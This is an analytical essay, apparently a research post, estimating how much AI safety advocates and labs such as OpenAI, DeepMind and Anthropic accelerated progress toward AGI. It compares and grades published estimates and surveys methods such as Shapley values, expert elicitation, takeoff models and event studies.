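OpenAI and DeepMind waited longer to publish, and they had more to keep secret. Cottier estimated that OpenAI could have published the GPT-3 paper four months earlier, and that DeepMind could have published the Gopher paper nine months earlier. Both seem to have waited partly because they were concerned about what others would do with the models. An OpenAI employee told the researcher Toby Shevlane that delaying the paper was one of the things the company could do "for AGI stuff", but added that "it's months, it doesn't really count".

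If GPT-3 sped up its rivals by only about six months, a four-month delay is large by comparison. The delay also fits the plan Hao attributes to Amodei, to build the model quickly and release it slowly.

### How much of the six months belongs to safety advocates

Suppose Amodei's team had never existed and OpenAI had trained a model like GPT-3 some months later. Its rivals would have learned from that model and been delayed by the same number of months. Their delay could not have exceeded six months, because Cottier estimates that they would have developed a similar model on their own by then. The probabilities in this table are invented, but they allow for both the team's leading role and the support it had from Sutskever, Brockman and Altman.

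| When OpenAI would have trained the model without the team | Delay to DeepMind and Google | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| At about the same time | None | 30% |
| Three months later | 3 months | 40% |
| Six or more months later, or never | 6 months | 30% |

0.3 × 0 + 0.4 × 3 + 0.3 × 6 = 3 months

Attributing half of Cottier's six-month estimate to AI safety advocates gives three months. Someone who thinks Altman would have insisted on a giant model anyway might attribute a tenth of it to them, and someone who thinks OpenAI would have stayed with small models might attribute nearly all of it. Cottier's interval of 1 to 18 months matters just as much, since half of that is two weeks to nine months.

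The three months is also only a head start in scaling language models. If later catch-up halves that lead, as Christiano guessed it would for leads gained in 2023, AGI would arrive about six weeks sooner.

Even this may give the team too much of the blame. Cottier found that, among the factors that weren't strictly necessary, publicity about what GPT-3 could do was the most important in speeding up other developers. Little of it came from the paper, which OpenAI had deliberately made dull. Google searches for GPT-3 stayed low for about seven weeks after the paper came out, then soared in July 2020, when people with early access began posting examples of it writing working software. They had access through OpenAI's commercial service, which Amodei had not wanted so soon, according to the critic of Anthropic. If that publicity caused most of the six-month speedup, Altman is more responsible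 for it than the safety team. But if Leahy is right that researchers at the big laboratories understood the paper at once, the publicity made little difference to them. Cottier could not tell whether the paper or the publicity had mattered more.

The study could also understate the safety team's effect, because it leaves out OpenAI itself. OpenAI built InstructGPT and ChatGPT on GPT-3 and its successors. If OpenAI had trained GPT-3 a year later, it would probably have released those products later too, even if DeepMind and Google had lost only six months. AGI arrives when the first developer builds it, so a delay to the leader could matter more than a delay to its rivals.

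Six months is the wrong starting point for estimating the effect of the whole movement, because Cottier imagined a world without GPT-3 in which DeepMind still had Irving and his memo. In a world without safety advocates, Irving might never have gone into this kind of work, and DeepMind might have started years later or not at all. Google would still have had the transformer, Meena and more computing power than almost anyone, so the estimate would depend mainly on how long its managers would have taken to see what they could do with them.

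## Why the figures differ and how far to trust them

Estimates of the speed-up range from a few days to more than ten years. The table lists the main ones, along with what each estimator imagined removing from history and what stake they had in the answer.

| Who estimated | What they removed | What they measured | Figure | Stated uncertainty | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cottier | GPT-3 | When DeepMind and Google scaled up | 6 months | 90% interval of 1 to 18 months | Little, though his employer was close to effective altruism |
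| Christiano, on himself | His work on RLHF and early language models | Arrival of powerful AI | A few days | A "wild" guess | Defending his own work |
| Christiano, on ChatGPT | ChatGPT's release | Arrival of AGI | 1 to 4 weeks | Hadn't thought about it much | RLHF had helped to build it |
| Habryka, on ChatGPT | ChatGPT | Arrival of AGI | 8 to 16 weeks | "Huge uncertainty" about one input | Had long argued that RLHF would help sell AI |
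| Habryka, on the community | People close to LessWrong | Arrival of AGI | "Quite large" | About a 3% chance of more than ten years | Had spent years building that community |
| The reader who questioned him | The safety movement | Arrival of AGI | Under 4 years | Doubted the ten-year head start it assumes | Worked in safety research |
| An angry reader | The safety movement | Arrival of AGI | About 5 years on average | None | "Very angry" about what had happened |
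| Someone debating Anthropic's effect | Anthropic | Arrival of AGI | 3 to 5 months | Called it vague | Wanted the companies to slow down |
| Tallinn | His own investments | Pace of AI | Little or nothing | Less sure about hiring | His money and his reputation |
| Altman | Yudkowsky | Arrival of AGI | None, but "more than anyone else" | "IMO" | Ran the company Yudkowsky's warnings most concerned |

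### How much of the gap is real

Christiano's estimate of a few days works out to about 4.4 days on his own figures, and the angry reader's estimate of five years is about 400 times longer. But Christiano was estimating the effect of one man's work over four years, while the reader was estimating the effect of thousands of people's work over two decades.

One can stretch Christiano's figures to cover the larger object. Suppose that 30 of the top 100 people speeding up AI were safety advocates, that each added the same 0.3% to its progress as Christiano, and that they kept it up from 2010 to 2023:

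30 × 0.003 × 13 years = 1.2 years

This is generous, because hardly any safety advocates were building AI in 2010, and adding up individuals gives only a rough estimate for a movement. Still, the gap falls from 400-fold to about fourfold without any change to Christiano's estimate for himself.

The gap is similar in the one case where two people estimated the same thing. The middle of Habryka's range for ChatGPT is 12 weeks and the middle of Christiano's is two and a half, a difference of a factor of about five. That is roughly how much people who know the field really disagree, which is enough to matter but far less than a factor of several hundred.

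Other differences are also smaller than they look. The angry reader gave an average, which a few extreme cases can pull up. Cottier's six months is a head start for two companies, and part of that lead will be gone by the time anyone builds AGI. After these adjustments, the remaining disagreement is mostly about what drives the history of technology.

### Hardware and money, or founders and choices

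Christiano described that disagreement himself in the comments under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, where he told Habryka that he tends to think "fundamentals matter more", while Habryka tends to think things are "more contingent and random". Fundamentals are things like cheap computing, available money and the number of trained researchers, as opposed to who met whom and what they decided. Christiano added that he found Habryka's way of assigning causes implausible for other technologies too.

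A good deal of history supports Christiano's view. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. In the most famous case, Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed patent papers for the telephone on the same day in 1876, so without Bell it might have arrived only slightly later. The list is a biased sample because it leaves out anything that only one person ever thought of, but it still shows that the claim "nobody else would have done it" needs evidence.

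Christiano also argued that AI research has diminishing returns to people working at the same time. If several teams are working on one problem, the others would soon have found much of what any one team finds. As an example with invented numbers, suppose progress grows with the square root of the number of equally good teams. Losing one of ten teams then slows progress by 5%, since √0.9 is about 0.95. Losing one of two slows it by 29%, and losing the only team stops it.

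So under the same model, a single laboratory is unimportant in a crowded field but very important in an empty one, and the other side's best evidence comes from the years when there were almost no AGI companies. "It's impossible to overstate how nonmainstream AGI was in 2014," Altman said in an interview quoted by Fortune (2025). He recalled that people were afraid to talk to him because he wanted to start an AGI effort. At a Y Combinator event reported by Barchart, he said that "we got very close to not starting OpenAI". He explained that AGI sounded crazy, he had a good job, and DeepMind seemed impossibly far ahead.

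If that is right, Altman would have stayed at Y Combinator had he been slightly more cautious. Chip factories would have kept running, but the company that trained GPT-3 might not have existed.

Founders often remember their odds as worse than they were, though, and Google bought DeepMind at the start of that year, so the idea can't have been quite as untouchable as Altman remembers. His remark about DeepMind also supports the fundamentals side, because if a rival was already impossibly far ahead, somebody would have gone on working towards AGI without OpenAI. OpenAI added a bet on scaling language models that DeepMind had not yet made.

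A more radical objection to the fundamentals view comes from AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit that scrutinises automated decision-making. Its *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) accuses people who worry about AGI of technological determinism. It argues that they start by speculating that AGI will exist, come to treat this as given, and then let it constrain every policy choice, when whether AGI exists should itself be a policy choice.

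This is a criticism of a way of thinking and offers no evidence about the pace of AI, but it shows a problem with every figure in the table. "Years earlier" means something only if AGI would have come eventually. If there is even a small chance that AGI would never have come without the person in question, the average speed-up has no finite value, and only the median or most likely figure makes sense.

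The belief that AI is inevitable can also be one of the causes of its development, as it was in Altman's 2015 email to Musk. Someone who is sure that others will build AI has a reason to build it first, and if enough people reason this way, they make the belief true.

### When one competitor draws in the next

The person who guessed that Anthropic had brought AGI forward by three to five months was generally suspicious of the argument that "others would have done it anyway", because people who make it assume they know the counterfactual and overlook how a new competitor affects everyone else. Another serious lab shows investors that competition is possible and makes the leader hurry. On this view, OpenAI had almost no equal in 2023 among companies with products on the market, and without Anthropic it could have waited longer to improve on ChatGPT, and then on GPT-4.

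A short sum shows how much this could matter. Suppose each new laboratory leads, on average, to r further laboratories that would not otherwise have existed, and each of those does the same. Removing one laboratory then removes

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 / (1 − r)

laboratories in all. If r is a half, that is two. If r is 0.8, it is five, which is as large as the whole disagreement between Christiano and Habryka about ChatGPT.

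The history of who founded AI companies suggests that r was well above zero for a while. According to Fortune (2023), Musk envisioned OpenAI as a counterweight to Google's power in AI. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, and Musk later started xAI to compete with OpenAI. After ChatGPT's release, Google announced its chatbot Bard, while Amazon and Meta "rushed to focus efforts" on the technology (Fortune, 2023). These reactions to ChatGPT are weaker evidence because all three companies already employed many AI researchers, so ChatGPT changed priorities more than it added researchers.

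The person who replied to the guess about Anthropic first argued that r is small, because with many companies in the field, the leader will feel pressure whatever any one of them does. The second argument is harder to rebut. Nearly everything a competitor brings forward, such as an impressive demonstration or a wave of investment, would have happened at some point before AGI anyway. If all of it happens three months sooner, AGI arrives at most three months sooner, however many knock-on effects there are. The critic had treated the three months as a minimum because the effects compound.

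That second answer works only if the knock-on events would eventually have happened anyway. The two sides disagree most about events that would otherwise never have happened. Such events are most plausible before about 2015 and least plausible after ChatGPT's release. The person who replied was likewise much more worried about acceleration in mid-2022 than a year later, after the boom had begun.

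### Credit that adds up to 200%

People who fully agree about what would have happened otherwise can still report very different shares of the effect. A commenter under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* gave the example of two co-founders, neither of whom would have gone ahead without the other. Each can truthfully claim all of the company's effect, so their claims add up to 200%.

OpenAI's recruitment of Ilya Sutskever may be a real example. Musk says he worked hard to get him, against opposition from Demis Hassabis. Fortune quotes Musk as saying, "It was mostly Demis on one side and me on the other," and reports that Altman says he "stalked" Sutskever at a conference. Both accounts may be true, and OpenAI may have needed both men's efforts to recruit him.

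The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, divides the effect so that the shares add up to 100%. Each person's share is the amount they add when they join, averaged over every order in which the people could join. If recruiting Sutskever gave AI a head start of 12 months and required both Altman and Musk, the first man to join would add nothing and the second would add all 12 months. Each man is second in one of the two possible orders, so each man's share is six months.

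The method also handles people who could have replaced each other. Suppose DeepMind's early funding was worth a 12-month head start and depended on Hassabis (counting Legg with him), Thiel, and an introduction that either Yudkowsky or Michael Vassar could have made, but nobody else would have.

| | Head start lost without this person alone | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | 12 months | 5 months |
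| Thiel | 12 months | 5 months |
| Yudkowsky | 0 months | 1 month |
| Vassar | 0 months | 1 month |
| Total | 24 months | 12 months |

Yudkowsky adds something only if he arrives after Hassabis and Thiel and before Vassar. That happens in 2 of the 24 possible orders, so he gets credit for a twelfth of the head start.

On these assumptions, Altman's claim that Yudkowsky did "more than anyone else" is plainly wrong about DeepMind. An assumption more favorable to the claim is that nobody else could have done what Yudkowsky did over ten years to make AGI a respectable subject for a rich investor. Yudkowsky then ties with Hassabis and Thiel at four months each.

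Altman's ranking, which puts Yudkowsky first, holds only if Yudkowsky was irreplaceable at both DeepMind and OpenAI and nobody else was. Suppose OpenAI sped up AI by another 12 months and needed Yudkowsky, Altman, Musk and Sutskever. Each gets three months of credit for it. Shares from separate projects are added together, so Yudkowsky has seven months in total, ahead of Hassabis and Thiel with four each. But if neither laboratory would have made progress without Geoffrey Hinton's work on neural networks, Hinton also gets a share of both, and he and Yudkowsky tie at 5.4 months.

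Shares can also be negative. In the profile that DT Next reprinted, Nate Soares, who wrote a book with Yudkowsky in 2025, joked that Yudkowsky "wrote 300% of the book" and that he himself wrote "another negative 200%". Similarly, if some safety advocates sped AI up by three years and others slowed it down by two, the movement's net speed-up is one year, and the first group's effect is three times the total.

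A Shapley value, though, depends on who is counted as a contributor as well as on what happened. Counting Legg separately from Hassabis cuts Yudkowsky's share of the DeepMind head start from 1 month to 0.6 months, even though the events of 2010 are the same. A Shapley value is also the wrong measure for deciding whether to make an introduction, because that decision depends on what would happen without the introduction.

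### Remembering one's own part

People tend to overestimate their share of joint work, even when they have no theory of how to divide credit. In 1979 the psychologists Michael Ross and Fiore Sicoly asked 37 married couples how responsible each spouse was for 20 household activities, such as making breakfast. Each spouse privately marked their share on a line, so a couple's accurate answers would have added up to the line's full length. The average total exceeded that length for 16 of the 20 activities, and 27 of the 37 couples overclaimed overall.

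Spouses also tended to overclaim responsibility for causing arguments, though less strongly, so vanity can't be the whole explanation. People remember their own actions, good or harmful, better than they remember other people's. An admission that "we" sped up AI could therefore overstate the group's role, just as a boast could.

Eugene Caruso, Nicholas Epley and Max Bazerman later asked business students at Harvard what share of their study group's work each had done, and the answers in a group added up to 139% on average. Correcting for that much overclaiming would cut Christiano's 4.4 days to 3.2, which hardly matters. But the error seems to grow with the size of the group, and AI researchers are a very large group. Habryka knew dozens of people in his community who had gone to work on AGI, and he could see far less of what everyone else in the field was doing.

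### Who gains from which answer

Admissions from Habryka's team are credible partly because they call the team's own work into question. *Where did/does Lightcone get the money to run?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes a statement by a member of Lightcone who had built the community's infrastructure for almost a decade and now had "great doubts" about whether it had been good for the world. The doubts began before FTX collapsed, and the collapse strengthened them. People don't often question years of their own work just to make an impression, although admitting harm also implies that the work mattered.

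Christiano's estimate of a few tenths of a percent is flattering because it puts him among the top 100 people accelerating AI, but it also lessens his blame because it amounts to only a few days of acceleration. Habryka had a record to defend too. He said he had been arguing for two years that RLHF would remove obstacles to selling AI, so a large effect from ChatGPT would prove him right.

He also raised a good test of good faith. He said some people had defended RLHF by saying others would have developed it anyway, while arguing that their own work on it made a difference. An estimator who assumes others would have done the same work when adding up its harms has to assume so when adding up its benefits too. Christiano mostly passes this test, since he claimed only that RLHF came earlier because of him and that the extra time was useful.

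Altman had the most obvious ulterior motive for his remark. Smoking Robot read it as retaliation against a critic in a public quarrel among the field's biggest names. The following month, TIME published Yudkowsky's call for a total halt to AI development, and such a halt would have closed Altman's company. If the remark was a taunt, Altman is unlikely to have checked its accuracy before posting it.

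### Looking back from after ChatGPT

Nearly all these estimates were made after ChatGPT came out, when everyone knew what had happened. Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 that people who know an outcome judge it to have been more likely. He had people read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and judge from the passage how likely each of four outcomes had been. Readers who weren't told the result gave a British victory a 34% chance, while those told that the British had won gave it 57%. Another group, told that the Gurkhas had won, gave that outcome a 38% chance, compared with 21% among readers who weren't told the result.

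Hindsight makes the AI boom look more inevitable than it was, and so makes everyone involved look more replaceable. Suppose a fair observer in 2015 would have given a 34% chance that someone else would soon start a laboratory like OpenAI. If hindsight raises that to 57%, the chance that OpenAI's founders were needed falls from 66% to 43%, and the expected speed-up falls by about a third.

Hindsight can inflate estimates of the speed-up too. Fischhoff's readers also rated facts as more relevant when they fitted the reported outcome. The introduction at the Singularity Summit looks like a turning point because DeepMind succeeded. Many conference introductions lead nowhere, so books don't mention them.

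Cottier guarded against this best, because he relied partly on trends in computing power from before GPT-3. None of these experiments found errors anywhere near a factor of 400. Ordinary bias might explain much of the fourfold or fivefold disagreement, but the rest of the gap comes from people measuring different things.

### Many articles, one witness

Repetition can make a claim look better supported than it is. Suppose the word of one well-informed witness triples the odds that a claim is true. Four witnesses with independent knowledge would then multiply the odds by 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81, but four writers who all got the claim from the same post would only triple them.

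The claim that Yudkowsky was critical to OpenAI is of the second kind, since the New York Times profile, Alton and the others who repeat it all rely on Altman. Mallaby's history of DeepMind separately supports the claim about the introduction to Thiel.

### A grade for each figure

Yudkowsky dislikes numbers of this sort. "Stop making up these numbers," he told the Times reporter, about forecasts of when AGI will arrive and how likely it is to kill everyone. He has a point about false precision, but people who choose safety work have to assume something about its side effects, and an explicit guess can be corrected. The grades here reflect how well each figure answers the question its estimator asked. An A would require direct evidence of what the other companies would have done, which nobody has.

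Cottier's estimate of six months is fairly trustworthy. He showed his steps, used evidence from before the event and gave an interval that reflected his uncertainty. The estimate is weaker because he relied on judgement for the final cut from 11 months to six.

Christiano's estimate that ChatGPT sped up AI by one to four weeks gets a B minus. He had barely thought about it, but ordinary assumptions about investment give similar results, and GPT-4 came out soon afterwards, which limits how much he could have underestimated the effect. Tallinn's claim that his money changed little also gets a B minus, since Anthropic could have raised it elsewhere. That grade doesn't cover the effect of any staff his name may have helped to attract.

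Christiano's estimate of a few days for his own work gets a C plus. The arithmetic is right, but the main input is a guess that could easily be wrong by a factor of five in either direction. The estimate also leaves out most of what RLHF did after 2020. Habryka's estimate of 8 to 16 weeks for ChatGPT gets a C. He laid out his inputs and corrected them in public, but his multiplier is probably too high.

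Among the figures for the movement, the questioner's limit of four years gets the highest grade, a C. Others can challenge the mechanism behind it, but it depends on how much research had to happen in sequence, which nobody has measured. Habryka's 3% chance of a speedup of more than a decade gets a C minus because it is believable but compatible with almost any average.

The estimate of three to five months for Anthropic gets a D because it rests on the assumption that earlier product releases bring AGI forward by almost the same amount of time. The angry reader's estimate of five years also gets a D because it came with no argument.

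Altman's ranking fails because it depends on assumptions that he didn't state and that the record mostly contradicts. His report that Yudkowsky helped DeepMind find funding would get a B on its own.

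## Methods that could give better estimates

Nobody has seriously tried to measure how much safety advocates sped up AI. Historians and economists have methods for answering similar questions, and several of those methods would work here.

### Breaking a claim into a chain

Someone who guesses in one go how much Yudkowsky sped up AI by introducing DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel has to think about investors in 2010, rival laboratories and the price of chips all at once. It is easier to estimate four quantities and multiply them:

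speed-up = p × d × f × c

- p is the chance that DeepMind would have lacked funding without the introduction.
- d is the number of months that this would have delayed DeepMind.
- f is the share of the delay that would have reached the frontier, meaning the most advanced AI anywhere. It is below one because other laboratories would have made some of the same progress.
- c is the share of the lead that remains after catch-up, when AGI arrives.

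Here are invented inputs for two people, one of whom doubts that the introduction mattered much.

| | Doubter | Believer |
|---|---|---|
| p, chance of no funding | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| d, delay to DeepMind | 24 months | 48 months |
| f, share reaching the frontier | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| c, share left after catch-up | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Expected speed-up | 0.72 months, or about three weeks | 13.4 months |

The believer's answer is nearly 19 times the doubter's, although no single input differs by more than a factor of 2.5, so two people could agree on nearly everything about 2010 and still reach very different estimates.

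The chain also shows which disagreements are worth pursuing. Thiel and the founders would probably have met anyway, so p should be low if the counterfactual removes only their introduction. With p at 0.1 and the believer's other inputs, the estimated speed-up is about two months. Since money for AI was much easier to find by 2014, a delay much longer than 48 months is hard to defend.

If each pair of inputs is a 90% interval and the errors are independent, the 90% interval for the answer is about 1.5 to 6.6 months. That is much narrower than three weeks to 13 months, because the four inputs are unlikely to all be at the same end of their ranges. But the errors probably aren't independent. If investors were more hostile in 2010 than people now think, both p and d should be higher, and if cheap hardware drives progress, both f and c should be lower.

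This chain also leaves out the possibility that DeepMind provoked Musk and Altman into starting OpenAI. One could add a second chain for that, but the two might count some of the same months twice. The result may look precise, but it is still a guess because it comes from multiplying four guesses.

### Asking experts separately

Few people know about both seed funding in 2010 and the economics of computing, so an organiser could ask people who invested in start-ups then about p and d, researchers from rival laboratories about f, and economists who study innovation about c. Each expert would write down low, middle and high values, with reasons, before seeing anyone else's. The organiser would then circulate the answers without names, let the experts argue, and have them answer again in private. RAND, an American research institute, developed a procedure like this in the 1950s and called it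 the Delphi method.

Experts should give their estimates before any discussion because people tend to stay close to the first number they hear. In the comments about the Lightcone Offices, the first figure was "more than a decade", and everyone who answered had read it. Asking each expert about only one step in the chain also makes it harder to aim for a particular total. Habryka and Christiano could both see what their inputs implied about RLHF, whereas a retired investor asked only how many funds would have listened to Hassabis has much less of a position to defend.

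Experts' ranges are usually too narrow. Around 1969, Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked Harvard business students for ranges that had a 98% chance of containing various true quantities. About 43% of the true values fell outside the students' ranges. The mathematician Roger Cooke's remedy is to include test questions whose answers the organiser knows, and to give more weight to experts whose ranges contain the truth about as often as they should. Here the test questions could be about the size and date of other technology investments around 2010.

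The wording of the questions also matters a great deal. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) cites a 2023 survey in which AI academics gave a median date for AGI of 2047 or 2116, depending on how the question defined it. The answers also changed a lot depending on whether the question gave a year and asked how likely AGI was by then, or gave a probability and asked for the year. An organiser would therefore have to define the end point exactly and ask each question both ways.

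Even well-calibrated experts could all be wrong about this. Doing well on test questions, whose answers can be checked, doesn't show that someone is good at judging how history would have gone otherwise. Nobody has ever learned, for example, what would have happened to DeepMind without Thiel.

### Running a model with and without the event

Catch-up is the hardest part of the chain to estimate from memory, but a forecaster can at least make the reasoning explicit by using a model of AI progress. The forecaster runs the model with and without an event and compares the dates at which AI reaches some milestone. The AI Futures Project used this method to estimate that Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

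The model's main measure of AI capability is effective compute. As Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains, this is the computing power used in training multiplied by the gain in efficiency from better software:

E = C × S

Here C is training compute and S is software efficiency. If a new algorithm lets a company reach the same capability with half the compute, S doubles. In the AI Futures Project's model, S grows at the rate R / S^β, where R is the amount of research effort and β describes how much harder improvements become to find as software gets better.

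Research effort depends on programming labour, computing power for experiments, and research taste, the forecasters' term for skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. As effective compute rises, AI takes over more of the programming and later more of the choice of experiments. This increases R, which makes S grow faster. The model runs from the automation of programming, through AI that matches the best human researcher's research taste, to AI that improves itself without people.

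Delaying a pretraining run postpones the company's increase in training compute, but S continues to rise. In most of the model's simulations, software accounts for most of the progress towards AGI. Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research, which Amodei expects to make up for "some (but far from all)" of the delay. When the run starts in January, it can use whatever the researchers have found since November.

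Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, describe the same effect in a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist to limit pretraining across the industry. Unless the limit also covers research on algorithms, companies will build up unused improvements. If a company later breaks the limit, or the limit is relaxed, the company could very quickly return to near its original path. They expect nearly every way of slowing AI down to leave a similar stock of unused algorithms, chips or finished models.

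A rough sum shows how six weeks can shrink to two or three days. Suppose the delayed model would have made Anthropic's research 6% faster than its existing models do. The company then loses 6% of its progress for 42 days:

0.06 × 42 = 2.5 days

The model itself is more complicated, and this calculation uses 6% to match its answer. But the calculation shows that the delay has so little effect because the researchers keep working, with tools that are only slightly worse.

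Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). This is compatible with the forecasters' estimate, since the delay could lose Anthropic much of its lead over OpenAI but hardly change when anyone builds dangerous AI. The same was probably true of DeepMind in 2010, when a year's delay would have been a disaster for Hassabis but might have made little difference to when AGI is built.

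Other delays grow instead of shrinking. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the same model with a wait before each new AI system can help with research. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. They say the delays aren't longer because research continues with the best system already in use, which is only slightly behind. Lifland's group had estimated that a 14-day wait would cause a delay of about four weeks, though to an earlier milestone. The agreement is a check on how people used the model, but not on whether the model is right.

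In one model, the share of a delay that reaches the end ranges from about 6% to more than 250%. Anyone who borrows a figure for c needs to know what kind of delay it came from. The effect of Thiel's money is hard to compare with either a single pause or a repeated wait, because without it DeepMind's whole programme would have started later.

To apply the method to safety advocates, someone would have to start a model in 2010, remove DeepMind's early funding and see when the simulated AI reached its 2026 level. Nobody seems to have done this. The AI Futures Project's model isn't suited to the task because it takes the growth of computing power as an input, and the main dispute about the early laboratories is whether they caused that growth. The modeller would have to add a rule for how much investors spend after an impressive result, and could make the estimated speed-up large or small by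 changing that rule.

The forecasts have also been unstable. The AI Futures Project (2026) reported in April that Lifland's median date for when programming would be automated had moved from early 2032 to mid-2030 in three months. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the model's original way of predicting this date had "huge weaknesses". That method relied on the length of the programming tasks that AI can complete, and nobody knows how long those tasks would have to be before AI could replace a company's programmers. By November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027.

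A model whose dates move by 18 months can still be useful for measuring a difference of three days. If it sets the threshold for AGI too high, both runs will give dates that are late by about the same amount, so subtracting one date from the other largely cancels the error. An error in how strongly AI speeds up its own development doesn't cancel, because it changes how long a lead lasts. The forecasters could test this by repeating the comparison with each set of past assumptions. They warned in their 2025 description that data support only some of the model's inputs and that the rest are intuitive guesses.

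### Measuring what safety research adds

The same forecasters have had to assume a figure for how much safety research speeds up AI. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* considers a rule that would make companies use 25% of their computing power for safety research and publish the results. The forecasters assume this would advance AI as much as using another 5% directly to make AI more capable, so computing power for safety counts a fifth as much as computing power for capabilities. That assumed ratio is twice the 10% that a commenter, apparently Christiano, guessed in 2023.

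Companies could measure this instead. The AI Futures Project suggests, as one option, that outside auditors with access to a company estimate what it would gain by using the findings of its safety research in its best models. For a method like RLHF, the company could train otherwise identical models with and without it, and see how much extra computing power the second needs to do equally well. Suppose a technique doubles efficiency while effective compute grows tenfold a year. By the formula used earlier for investment, it is worth

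ln 2 / ln 10 = 0.30 years, or about 3.6 months

That lead would last only until someone else found a substitute. The experiment also can't measure how much a better product attracts customers and investors, which is most of what Habryka worried about.

### Discoveries that more than one person made

If two groups make the same discovery independently, neither was essential, and the time between them shows how much later the discovery would have come without the first group. In the early 1960s the sociologist Robert Merton and Elinor Barber studied 264 discoveries of this kind. In about a fifth of cases, the independent discoveries came within a year of each other, but in about a third they were spread over ten years or more. So even if someone else would have made a discovery, it could have come many years later.

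In modern AI, the wait before a second group publishes the same method can be much shorter. In December 2013, Diederik Kingma and Max Welling at the University of Amsterdam published the variational autoencoder, a network that learns to generate data such as images. A group at DeepMind published essentially the same method the next month.

The method gives a clear result for scaling laws, which henryaj credits to a small group of effective altruists. Researchers at the Chinese company Baidu reported in December 2017 that neural networks' errors fall along a predictable curve as data increases, in language modelling and other tasks. In September 2019 a group based at MIT published a formula covering both the amount of data and the size of the model. OpenAI's paper followed in January 2020. The Baidu group wasn't fully independent of OpenAI, since Amodei had worked in Baidu's Californian laboratory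 until 2015, but somebody would have found such laws without OpenAI's safety team.

However, neither Baidu nor the MIT group went on to train anything like GPT-3. Several groups can afford to develop the same idea at once, but very few can spend $12 million testing it. A list of simultaneous discoveries is therefore better evidence of how replaceable Christiano's methods were than of how replaceable Amodei's ten thousand chips were.

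To use this evidence properly, a researcher would take all the important advances in AI between, say, 2012 and 2022, and search drafts, code and conference submissions for other groups that were close to the same result. Published papers alone would mislead, because once OpenAI publishes a method, a group that would have found it three years later reads the paper instead, so only the short gaps between discoveries are visible. Two groups can also seem independent when both took the idea from the same source. If DeepMind and OpenAI both began work on a problem because they had read Yudkowsky, their simultaneous success would not show that Yudkowsky was replaceable.

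### What happens when a leading scientist dies

Pierre Azoulay, an economist at MIT, and his colleagues have studied what happens to research when an important scientist dies early. Early deaths are better evidence than departures caused by quarrels or failing projects, because they have much less to do with how well a field was going. When someone leaves because of trouble in the field, that trouble may also have slowed the work.

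*Superstar Extinction* (2010), by Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang, examined 112 eminent life scientists who died early and unexpectedly. The economists compared the scientists' co-authors with similar researchers whose eminent co-authors had survived. After a scientist died, their co-authors' output, adjusted for journal quality, fell by 5% to 8% on average and did not recover.

*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), a later study by Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, compared the subfields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active with subfields whose leaders survived. After a death, papers by the scientist's collaborators fell by about a fifth, while papers by everyone else rose by about 8%. The newcomers' work was especially likely to become highly cited. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge a leader who was still alive.

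These results favour Christiano's view that individuals matter less than fundamentals. Losing a star scientist harmed the people close to them but did not stop the subfield, and in some ways helped it. If AI is similar, Habryka may have overestimated his community's effect because he looked at the people closest to its leaders.

AGI research around 2010 differed a lot from the life sciences, though. When an eminent biologist dies, thousands of trained people can take up the subject, and the government keeps funding it. DeepMind had neither advantage at first. Counting papers is also a poor way to measure delay, because a subfield could keep publishing at the same rate and still make its most important discovery five years later.

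The nearest equivalent in AI is Amodei's departure from OpenAI with much of the GPT-3 team around the end of 2020. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two years later, and then GPT-4, which suggests that by then it could do without the people who had led its scaling. But they left because of disagreements, OpenAI kept their methods, and they built a competitor, so their departure is weak evidence of what OpenAI would have done if they had never joined.

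### Before and after a release

An event study compares what happened after a dated event with the outcome expected from earlier trends or an unaffected comparison group. Economists often use share prices, which react within days. *Generative AI and Firm Values* (Andrea Eisfeldt, Gregor Schubert and Miao Ben Zhang, 2023) sorted American companies by how much of their employees' work AI like ChatGPT could do. After ChatGPT's release, the shares of the most exposed companies beat those of the least exposed by about 0.4% a day. Investors were evidently surprised, which supports Habryka's belief that the release itself changed people's minds.

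Spending on AI is a more relevant measure. Large technology companies announce their spending plans every quarter, and only one round of announcements, in late January and early February 2023, fell between the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, which makes it a useful test of ChatGPT's effect. Meta cut its planned capital spending for the year from $34–37 billion to $30–33 billion. Google's parent company expected to spend about as much as in 2022, with more for computing and less for offices. An event study of these budgets would find little immediate effect on total spending, though Google's shift towards computing is what one would expect if ChatGPT had mattered.

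Counting everything that happened after ChatGPT's release could overstate its effect. Microsoft announced a new investment of billions of dollars in OpenAI in January 2023, but The Wall Street Journal had reported in October 2022, before the release, that the two companies were in advanced talks. ChatGPT may have increased the sum or sped up the deal, but it did not start the negotiation.

Hiring data would need even more care. Google and Microsoft together announced 22,000 job cuts in January 2023, so a simple count of jobs before and after ChatGPT would make it look as if ChatGPT had reduced companies' interest in technology. A better study would compare the number of language-model researchers and roboticists that the same company hired each month. Job advertisements and public career histories provide most of the dates.

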